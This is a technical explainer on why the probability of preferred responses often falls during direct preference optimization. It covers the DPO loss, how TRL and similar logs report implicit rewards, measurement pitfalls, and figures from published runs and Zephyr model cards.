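# How often and how far the probability of preferred responses falls during direct preference optimization

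## What is measured when a preferred response becomes less likely?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on these pairs. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

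In many published runs of direct preference optimization, the preferred response becomes less likely, although one might expect training to make it more likely. The other response loses even more probability, and the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) keeps improving. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Whether a run shows it, and how large the fall looks, depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

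### Response probabilities and the reference model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Because this product is usually tiny, researchers use its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens with an average token log-probability of -1 has a log-probability of -100, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The model would almost never produce that exact response, but researchers can track how its log-probability changes during training.

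The preferred response in a pair is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. DPO measures change relative to a frozen reference model, which is usually the model as it stood when DPO began. Rafailov and colleagues used a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. Where no such model was available, they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

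### The loss

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is

$$
\ell = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)
$$

and the loss for a dataset is the average of this over all pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected response.
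- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same response under the reference model.
- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number that the developer sets before training. It multiplies the log-probability changes.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

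The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the logarithm of each fraction in the formula measures how far a response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. Beta times this change is the response's implicit reward. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, $m$. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the whole loss as $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. When the model in training starts identical to the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows.

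*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats $\sigma(m)$ in the DPO loss as the predicted probability that the first response is the preferred one. On this view, DPO trains a preference classifier built from a language model's own probabilities, and a good classifier only has to identify which response is preferred.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes. In a hypothetical pair with beta at 0.1, training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from -100 to -110 and that of the rejected response from -105 to -145.

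| | Reference model | Trained model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | -100 | -110 | -10 | -1 |
| Rejected response | -105 | -145 | -40 | -4 |

The margin is -1 minus -4, which is 3. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049, and the predicted probability that the chosen response is better has risen from 50% to about 95%. Both responses are less likely than before, but the log-probability gap between them (the same comparison without beta or the reference model) has widened from 5 to 35.

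A model could have reached the same loss if the chosen response had gained 30 units while the rejected one did not change, or if the chosen response had gained 10 while the rejected one lost 20. Raising or lowering both changes by the same amount leaves the margin and the loss unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that the objective depends on the relative margin and does not directly constrain absolute likelihoods. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers the extreme case in which the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The margin then grows without limit, so training can reduce the loss whatever probability the chosen response still has.

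This can look at odds with how Rafailov and colleagues describe the training step. In their account the gradient has one part that raises the likelihood of the chosen response and another that lowers the likelihood of the rejected one, both with the weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. But the two parts act on the same parameters. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on one pair then changes the chosen response's log-probability by roughly

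$$
\eta\, \beta\, \sigma(-m) \left( \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^- \right)
$$

The first term in the brackets is the upward push on the chosen response. The second is the effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. When the second term exceeds the first, the chosen response's probability falls. The margin still rises, because its change is proportional to $\lVert g^+ - g^- \rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form for finding the pairs most prone to displacement, using the model's internal representations of the two responses in place of the gradients. In a real run, steps taken on other pairs also change the chosen response's probability, so the formula captures only part of the total change.

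### Converting a fall into probabilities

When the log-probability of a response falls by 10, that exact sequence of tokens becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely. If the response is 100 tokens long, the average token log-probability falls by only 0.1, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities falls to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, of its former value. Some tokens may lose far more than 10% of their probability and others nothing. In the worked example, this mean falls from 0.37 to 0.33.

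The table gives the results of the same calculation for other falls. The last two columns give the implicit reward for each, as it would appear in a training log.

| Fall in log-probability | Whole response less likely by a factor of | Average token keeps (100 tokens) | Average token keeps (500 tokens) | Implicit reward, beta 0.1 | Implicit reward, beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.998 | -0.1 | -0.01 |
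| 10 | 22,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | -1 | -0.1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.61 | 0.90 | -5 | -0.5 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.37 | 0.82 | -10 | -1 |

An implicit reward of -1 can therefore mean a fall of 10 or 100 in log-probability, depending on beta. Comparing two runs with different betas requires dividing each reward by its own beta. The per-token change also depends on response length, which training logs do not always show.

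### The definition of likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues give the phenomenon a formal definition. Let $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ be the parameters before preference training on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ the parameters afterwards, and suppose that training succeeded in the plain sense that the loss is lower at the end than at the start. Likelihood displacement has occurred for the dataset if

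$$
\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)
$$

that is, if the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends lower than it began. It has occurred for a single pair if $\ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$. The pair in the worked example qualifies, since -110 is below -100.

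The definition sets no minimum size, so an average fall of 0.01 counts as much as one of 100. It depends only on the two endpoints, not on the path between them. The inequality also leaves out the rejected response, whereas *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes displacement as a tendency of both responses' probabilities to approach zero. Nor does the definition separate harmful displacement from harmless displacement. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

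### What the training software logs

Many readers see the fall in their training metrics. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, logs several metrics during training and evaluation, which its *DPO Trainer* documentation defines. `rewards/chosen` is the average implicit reward of the chosen responses, and `rewards/rejected` is the same average for the rejected responses. `rewards/margins` is the average difference between the two rewards, and `rewards/accuracies` is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. `logps/chosen` is the log-probability of the chosen responses, without comparison to a reference model or scaling by beta.

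For the worked pair, a log would show a margin of 3, an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 0.049, all of which look excellent. The fall shows only in `rewards/chosen`, at -1, and in `logps/chosen`, at -110, down from -100. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page described a rising reward margin as a sign that the model was improving and generating better responses, but a user who watched only the margin would have missed the fall.

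Because beta is positive, `rewards/chosen` has the same sign as the change in log-probability. It is negative when the chosen responses are, on average, less likely under the trained model than under the reference model, zero when there is no average change, and positive when they are more likely. The name "reward" can obscure this, because the zero point is arbitrary when a reward is read as a measure of quality. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to both rewards of a pair leaves the implied preferences unchanged if that amount depends only on the prompt. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asks what a chosen reward of 15 and a rejected reward of -35 could mean, since they are plainly not probabilities. The reply explains that they are scaled differences of log-probabilities. The chosen responses in that run had therefore become more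 likely, but the size of the increase can't be calculated without the value of beta.

Comparing a response's probability with its probability under the reference model shows how much it has changed since training began only if the reference model is the starting model. TRL uses the starting model by default, but a user can supply a different reference model, and an optional setting updates the reference model at intervals during training. With these updates, `rewards/chosen` can stay near zero while the probability of the chosen responses falls steadily, because their probability under the reference model falls too.

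During training, the software averages `logps/chosen` over the pairs it has just processed, so the curve fluctuates with the length and predictability of those responses. The implicit reward removes much of that noise by comparing the trained model with the reference model on the same responses.

Other packages may scale their figures differently. In the documentation for its Tinker training service, Thinking Machines defines the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards. But its sample log shows rewards of 0.0536 and 0.0322 next to a margin of 0.0021, a tenth of the difference between the two rewards. The logged loss, 0.684, is too low for an average margin of 0.0021 but fits one of about 0.021. If beta was 0.1 in that run, the logged margin is probably multiplied by beta twice.

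### Choices that make reports hard to compare

Some reports sum log-probabilities over the response and others average them over its tokens. Lambert and the earlier TRL page both describe the DPO loss as using the sum, and the TRL page adds that IPO, a related method, uses the average. The current TRL page describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned to the tokens in the chosen response, which is ambiguous. The two measures always move in the same direction for a single response, but their averages over a dataset can move in opposite directions. For example, if the summed log-probability of a 500-token response falls by 20 and that of a 20-token response rises by 4, the average change per response is -8, but the average of the per-token changes is +0.08. If a log also gives `rewards/chosen`, a reader can check which convention applies. On a fixed set of pairs, with the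 starting model as reference, beta times the change in a summed `logps/chosen` should equal the reward.

The result also depends on which pairs are scored. Razin and colleagues define displacement over the training set, so testing for it requires scoring every training pair again with the final model. Pipano and colleagues do this at several checkpoints. In an ordinary training curve, the software scores each pair during the first pass through the data before the model has learned from it. A one-epoch training curve is in that respect closer to a measurement on held-out pairs, which the model never trains on, than to Razin and colleagues' definition.

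The average change across many pairs can have the opposite sign from the change in most of them. If nine chosen responses rise by 2 each and a tenth falls by 40, the average change is -2.2, so the dataset shows displacement although 90% of its pairs do not. With the signs reversed, 90% of the pairs fall and the average rises. Pipano and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the full distribution of changes with its mean and median. They also report the share of responses falling in the first epoch that kept falling in each later one. This is easy to misread as the share of all responses that fell.

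Finally, reports compare different points in training. The formal definition by Razin and colleagues compares the end with the beginning, but for their experiments with one-token responses they tabulate the largest drop at any point in training. The choice affects the result for a run in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) with an added fine-tuning term, where the chosen reward dips temporarily but is roughly flat at the end. The lowest value would show a fall, while the final value would show almost none. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, measures from the peak instead. The chosen reward in its DPO run climbs early, then declines to about +2, and the paper counts the decline as likelihood displacement. If the reference model was the starting model, this would not count under the definition by Razin and colleagues, because a reward of +2 means the chosen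 responses are still more likely than they were at the start.

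## How often do published runs show the fall?

Published training curves show the probability of the chosen response falling in models as small as GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and as large as a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. It rises in other curves, and some papers contain both results. These reports show that the fall is easy to produce, but not what share of DPO runs have it.

### The first reports

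Later papers credit the observation of this fall to *Smaug*, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues published in February 2024. According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), *Smaug* found that the log-probability of the chosen response fell during DPO when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. *Rethinking DPO* lists seven papers from 2024 on DPO's failure to promote chosen responses, including *Smaug* and the paper by Razin and colleagues.

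Some developers of large models responded by adding to the loss a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. *Rethinking DPO* lists the Nemotron-4 340B technical report among the works that proposed this term to stop the chosen response from losing probability. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds the same term to steady training and cites the Llama 3 report as a precedent. Developers who add the term probably saw a fall or feared one, but its use doesn't show how large any fall was.

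### Runs with published settings

The table lists runs for which a paper describes in words which way the probability of preferred responses moved and gives most of the settings. UltraFeedback, which appears twice, is a widely used collection of about 64,000 prompts with responses from several language models. GPT-4 scored the responses.

| Report | Model | Preference data | Beta | Learning rate | Pairs scored | Chosen log-probability |
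|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, October 2024 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | TL;DR summaries | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Held-out | Up in one passage, down in another |
| Yuan and colleagues, October 2024 | Llama-3 8B Instruct | TL;DR summaries | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Held-out | Down |
| Yuan and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-2 small | Sentiment labels, one word | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated | Up |
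| Yuan and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-2 small | Sentiment labels, short shared ending | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated | Down |
| Yuan and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-2 small | Sentiment labels, long shared ending | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated | Down further |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral Nemo 12B Instruct | The model's own responses, prompts based on UltraFeedback | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Not stated | Down, under a modified DPO loss |
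| *Rethinking DPO*, June 2025 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1% of UltraFeedback, 100 epochs | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Not stated | Down |

The highest learning rate is 100 times the lowest, and the chosen response loses probability at both. Beta is 0.1 in every row, so these runs can't show whether the fall depends on beta.

### Opposite directions on the same data

The two TL;DR runs come closest to a controlled comparison of models. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people compared. Yuan and colleagues started from the released instruction-tuned models, without supervised fine-tuning on the summaries. They trained both models for one epoch (a single pass through the data) using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and tracked the average log-probabilities on evaluation pairs.

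The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries trended upwards for Mistral 7B, especially towards the end of training, and downwards for Llama-3 8B. The gap between them widened in both runs, so DPO achieved its objective each time. Within each run, the two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from step to step. The plot axes are marked from -150 to -125 for Mistral and from -120 to -105 for Llama-3, which suggests total movements of no more than a few tens of units.

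The same paper later compares DPO with eight other losses on Mistral 7B and the same dataset. There it describes DPO as lowering both log-probabilities, which contradicts its earlier description of a rise. Different settings don't explain the contradiction, because the appendix gives one dataset, one learning rate, one batch size and one DPO beta for all the TL;DR experiments. The DPO axis in the later comparison is marked from -150 to -130, close to the range in the earlier plot, so the two plots may well show the same run.

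The caption that describes a rise seems more reliable than the later passage. It covers only that plot and mentions a detail of the curve's shape, and the introduction uses the plot to show that DPO can make rejected responses more likely. The later passage covers nine losses at once and refers to the introductory plot where it evidently means the nine-panel comparison, which suggests that nobody updated the wording when the plots changed. Anyone who cites the Mistral run as a rise should still mention the conflict.

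If the rise is real, the dataset and the training settings don't determine the direction on their own. Yuan and colleagues account for such differences with the first-order estimate of a gradient step given earlier. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$, a step on one pair lowers the chosen response's log-probability when

$$
c > \frac{\lVert g^+ \rVert}{\lVert g^- \rVert}
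$$

and raises the rejected response's log-probability when

$$
c > \frac{\lVert g^- \rVert}{\lVert g^+ \rVert}.
$$

Both conditions can't hold at once, because a cosine never exceeds 1. When the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, however, a modest difference in length is enough to satisfy one of them. For the TL;DR runs, Yuan and colleagues plot the cosine on an axis marked from 0.80 to 0.90. At a cosine of 0.85 the threshold is a length ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.18:

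| Gradient lengths at a cosine of 0.85 | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected gradient more than 18% longer | Falls | Falls further |
| Lengths within 18% of each other | Rises | Falls |
| Chosen gradient more than 18% longer | Rises further | Rises |

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, as many people expect, only when the two gradients have similar lengths. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer, which would make both probabilities fall together more often than they rise together. Their observation covers only the models and data they examined, and they give no count.

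### Shared words after the point of difference

The GPT-2 runs in the table use the same model and differ only in the wording of the responses. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 small, then trained it with DPO to label short statements from Twitter as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the correct label, and the rejected response gave the opposite one. In the simplest version, each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". A second version added "sentiment" after the label, and a third added "sentiment based on my judgement".

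The chosen log-probability rose with one-word responses, fell with the short ending, and fell further with the long ending. The correct label was equally easy to identify in all three versions, so whether the log-probability rose or fell depended on words that carry no information about the preference.

A simplified model in the same paper predicts this pattern. Its two responses are identical except for one word in the middle. The words before that point have the same context in both responses, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel exactly. At the differing word, the chosen response's log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p^+ + p^-$, which is never negative. Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected word at that position.

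The losses come from the identical words that follow the word where the two responses differ. DPO pushes the probability of each shared word up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. The push on a word with probability $p$ is proportional to $1 - p$, so it weakens as $p$ rises. If the model predicts the shared ending better after the chosen word than after the rejected one, the upward push is weaker than the downward push. When the same update affects both contexts, the net effect is to lower the probability of the shared words. With enough shared words, these losses outweigh the gain on the word that differs.

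This fits *Smaug*'s finding that chosen responses lose probability when the paired responses are nearly the same. It also suggests that two datasets with equally good labels can produce opposite curves if one contains more repeated text. But in the model, the chosen word makes the ending more predictable, which may not be true of ordinary prose.

The experiments also match the theory less closely than the curves suggest. For the versions with a shared ending, the measured gradients met the condition under which the chosen response should become more probable, but its probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too rough here. Steps on other pairs may also have contributed, since the condition considers only one pair at a time. The 18% threshold for the TL;DR runs therefore indicates how easily the direction can change, but it can't predict the outcome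 of a particular run. One-word responses don't guarantee a rise either, since Razin and colleagues report falls for single-token responses.

### Training on the model's own responses

Most of the runs in the table use off-policy data, meaning responses that the model in training did not generate. Shen and colleagues trained in repeated rounds on on-policy data, which the model generates itself. In each round, the current model generated new prompts and several candidate responses to each. A separate ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and worst candidates as the chosen and rejected responses. After one epoch on these pairs (20,000 by default), the updated model generated the next round's data and became the new reference model.

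The paper's plot of implicit rewards shows the log-probability of both responses falling during training. That run used α-DPO, which multiplies the reference model's log-probability gap by $1+\alpha$ inside the usual formula, so it is not direct evidence about plain DPO. But the change is probably small. The update still pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, and only the size of that weight differs. The values of α tested for this loss lie between 0.02 and 0.05. For a sample of responses that Mistral 7B generated itself, the average log-probability gap was 2.6, so with beta at 0.1 the modification shifts the term inside the logistic function by at most about 0.013 for an average pair. It can matter more for pairs with a large gap. Plain DPO would probably have produced a similar curve in this setup, but the paper doesn't plot one.

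On-policy responses also start with a higher probability, so they have much less room to rise. Shen and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token under Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. It was -1.140 for chosen responses from UltraFeedback, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.32. For chosen responses that the model had generated itself, it was -0.268, or about 0.76.

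There is a stricter limit as well. If the reference model generated the responses by plain sampling, the expected change in the log-probability of a fresh sample is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[ \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\right) \le 0 .
$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the responses it used to write. If both responses in each pair were sampled from the model before the change, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can rise only if that of the rejected responses falls by at least as much.

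The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected summaries could rise for Mistral on TL;DR because Mistral did not generate those summaries. With on-policy data, the probability of the two responses taken together must fall somewhat, and it is an open question whether the rejected response accounts for all of that fall. This constraint applies to new samples, since a model can memorise the responses it trains on and raise their probability. It is also only approximate for the pairs in *AIPO*, because the best and worst of several candidates are not a random draw.

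Shen and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the model's output distribution is shifting. In their experiments, benchmark scores improved while the probability of the chosen responses fell.

### Rises outside the table

The chosen reward is also positive in three logs already discussed: the Hugging Face forum thread's, Tinker's sample log and the log of the DPO run in *ACPO*. In the Tinker log, the log-probability of the chosen responses rises only slightly, by about 0.5 if beta was 0.1.

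Each of these is a single log, which isn't strong evidence by itself. But the forum user wanted help reading a metric, and the log in the Tinker documentation is there as an example. There was no reason in either case to look for a run in which the probability falls or rises, whereas there is for most research papers on the subject.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

The three papers in the table all propose a change to DPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest two new training methods, Shen and colleagues add an NLL term to their modified loss, and *Rethinking DPO* introduces a loss that limits the influence of the rejected response. A curve in which the chosen response loses probability helps to explain why such a change is worth making, so researchers have more reason to print it than a curve in which the probability rises.

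The Qwen run in *Rethinking DPO* was meant to make the training dynamics easy to see, and its settings were far from those of ordinary training. It went through about 640 pairs 100 times, which is about as many training examples as one pass through the full dataset, but with the same few pairs repeated. The learning rate was 50 to 100 times higher than in the paper's main experiments, which ran for at most three epochs. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell visibly, with the rejected one falling more sharply. By the end, the KL divergence from the reference model had reached 372.

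The main experiments included DPO runs on UltraFeedback with Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on a reasoning dataset with the smaller model. The paper reports benchmark scores for these more typical runs but no curves of chosen log-probability. Shen and colleagues likewise trained Mistral 7B with plain DPO on four versions of their preference data and published benchmark scores and response lengths. Those results don't show whether the probability of the chosen responses rose or fell.

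Even a moderate preference for printing falls would distort a count. Suppose that a share $q$ of all DPO runs shows the fall and that researchers are $k$ times as likely to publish a curve when it does. The share of published curves with a fall is then

$$
\frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}.
$$

With $k = 5$, a true share of 20% would appear as 56%, and a true share of 50% would appear as 83%. No one has measured $k$, so the true share $q$ can't be calculated from the published curves.

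Another difficulty is whether to count curves or papers. Yuan and colleagues also plot DPO runs for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Counting each curve would give their paper more weight than the other two together, while counting each paper once would hide that its runs go in different directions. Runs that share a dataset and a codebase also aren't independent. Yuan and colleagues call the joint movement of the two log-probabilities a "widely-existing phenomenon", but they demonstrate it with experiments on TL;DR, which can't establish how common it is elsewhere.

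Some falls also go unreported because developers who watch only the loss and the margin never notice them. An unbiased estimate would require sampling DPO runs without regard to their outcome and measuring chosen log-probability the same way in each.

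## How far does the probability fall, and when does the fall begin?

Few papers report the numbers behind their curves. Sasaki and Sato report them for one very long run, in which the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 between the first epoch and the thousandth. In public logs of ordinary runs, which last one to three epochs, it falls by 43 to 105. In most of those logs, it holds steady or rises for a short time before it starts to fall.

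### A thousand epochs on 100 pairs

Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. The released model served as both the starting point and the reference model. They summed log-probabilities over each response and averaged them over the same 100 training pairs:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Log-probability gap |
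|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -247.2 | -258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | -280.5 | -334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | -308.3 | -436.9 | 128.6 |

The differences between the rows give the size and speed of each fall:

| Interval | Chosen fall | Rejected fall | Chosen fall as a share of rejected fall | Chosen fall per epoch | Rejected fall per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 to 100 | 33.3 | 75.6 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
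| Epoch 100 to 1,000 | 27.8 | 102.4 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Epoch 1 to 1,000 | 61.1 | 178.0 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

More than half of the fall in the chosen responses' probability came in the first tenth of the run. After epoch 100, the probability of the chosen responses fell about 11 times more slowly per epoch than before, and that of the rejected responses about 7 times more slowly. The figures start after the first epoch, so they leave out any change during it.

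In ordinary practice, a model sees tens of thousands of pairs one to three times each. The GPT-2 run used only 100 pairs and repeated them 1,000 times. That is 100,000 examples in total, fewer than in three epochs on UltraFeedback, but a model of this size can memorise 100 pairs. The later epochs therefore show what DPO does to a model that already separates nearly all its training pairs, which is what Sasaki and Sato wanted to study.

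Epoch counts also don't compare well between models, since a large model can evidently get as far in three epochs as a small one does in hundreds. For each pair, Sasaki and Sato added up the weight $\sigma(-m)$ that the loss gave it during training. This weight shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so pairs the model has learned add little more to their totals. In a separate measurement on 1,000 pairs, the tenth of pairs with the largest totals held 44% of all the weight for GPT-2 Medium after 1,000 epochs. After three epochs, the share was also 44% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Llama-3 8B.

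### Ordinary runs

The best public records of ordinary runs come from the Zephyr family, chat models built on Mistral 7B. Zephyr-7B-beta was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback. Its model card (the page published with a model's weights), Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, lists the chosen and rejected log-probabilities on held-out pairs every 100 steps. Hugging Face published similar logs for two one-epoch runs, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* and *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*. The second run used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory.

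A user also uploaded a three-epoch run as *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*. Its model card doesn't identify the dataset, but the steps and batch size imply about 62,000 pairs per epoch, which is consistent with UltraFeedback.

The cards list neither beta nor the log-probabilities before training, but both can be calculated from the rewards. In the Zephyr-7B-beta log, for example, the chosen reward fell by 4.56 between steps 100 and 5,800 while the chosen log-probability fell by 45.6, so beta was 0.1.

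| Run | Epochs | Beta | Chosen at start | Chosen at end | Chosen fall | Rejected fall | Chosen fall as a share of rejected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 3 | 0.1 | -254.2 | -299.5 | 45.2 | 83.2 | 0.54 |
| User's three-epoch run | 3 | 0.1 | -296.5 | -339.7 | 43.2 | 80.7 | 0.53 |
| One-epoch run | 1 | 0.01 | -263.4 | -368.4 | 105.0 | 204.8 | 0.51 |
| One-epoch QLoRA run | 1 | 0.01 | -250.2 | -336.2 | 86.1 | 152.5 | 0.56 |

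The chosen responses lost a little over half as much log-probability as the rejected ones in all four runs, despite different betas and training lengths. The ratio was smaller for GPT-2 Medium, but those figures come from pairs the model had trained on a thousand times. With that much repetition, the model probably learns to distinguish those particular responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected one lowers that of the chosen one less.

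The size of the fall is also fairly repeatable. In the one-epoch run, the chosen reward ended at -1.05. Other people have uploaded runs with the same starting model and dataset. The chosen reward ended at -1.05 in one *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* repeat with a different random seed, at -1.03 in a second repeat and at -1.07 in a third. If beta was 0.01 in each run, the four falls lie between 103 and 107. A fourth repeat ended at only -0.65, a fall of 65 at the same beta. Its model card names a locally stored fine-tuned model as the starting point, so it may have begun from different weights.

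Theory gives a minimum for the fall but no maximum. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also solves a version of the RLHF problem that penalises departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset. If, for each prompt, some response outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those inside it, the optimal model for this version gives every response in the dataset at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. This is a fall of at least 1 in log-probability. The falls in the table are 43 to 105 times this minimum. A run in which the chosen responses gain probability doesn't contradict the result, since real training needn't reach that optimum.

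### Does the fall start at once?

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025), Jian, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct with DPO on what they call a "probing dataset". The log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. Their description doesn't give the size of the dataset or the step at which the decline began.

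They also tracked $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$, whose sign determines whether each step raises or lowers the probability of the chosen response. It started positive and turned negative, consistent with the rise and decline in that probability. The sign probably changed because the rejected gradient gets longer during training. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a length close to zero when the token is almost certain and above 1 when the token is very unlikely. Each step that makes the rejected response less likely therefore tends to strengthen the next push against it, until the side effect on the chosen response outweighs the direct upward push.

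The probability of preferred responses doesn't always fall. In a second experiment, Jian and colleagues asked the same model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They trained on five correct answers as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, and the average log-probability of the correct answers rose. They also did a more typical run on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with beta at 0.5 and a batch size of 4, which makes one epoch about 1,250 steps. They plot smoothed curves for this run but describe the DPO ones only as noisy and less stable than those of their own method.

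The Zephyr logs do give step numbers. The table shows how far the chosen log-probability had moved from its starting value at the early entries:

| Run | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | +0.4 | -0.3 | +0.4 | -0.2 | -2.6 | 32 |
| User's three-epoch run | +1.3 | +0.3 | -2.2 | -2.9 | -1.8 | 64 |
| One-epoch run | -41.0 | -91.2 | -86.5 | -109.3 | – | 128 |
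| One-epoch QLoRA run | +4.5 | -23.0 | -44.4 | -59.6 | -72.2 | 64 |

In both three-epoch runs, the chosen responses were still within 0.3 of their starting value after about 12,800 pairs, and clearly below it a few thousand pairs later. The QLoRA run had the largest early rise, and even its rejected responses gained 1.2 in the first 100 steps. Only the one-epoch run with full training shows a fall at its first entry, but that entry also came after 12,800 pairs, so the run may have had a brief rise before it.

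The learning-rate schedule probably explains part of the delay. In all four runs, the learning rate rose from zero to its peak over the first tenth of training, a phase called warmup. Warmup lasted about 580 steps for Zephyr-7B-beta, 290 for the user's three-epoch run, 95 for the QLoRA run and 48 for the one-epoch run. In the first three, the chosen log-probability stayed near or above its starting value until roughly the end of warmup. In the one-epoch run, warmup had ended well before the first log entry. A log that starts at step 100 can make a fall look immediate in one run and delayed in another, even if both models follow a similar path.

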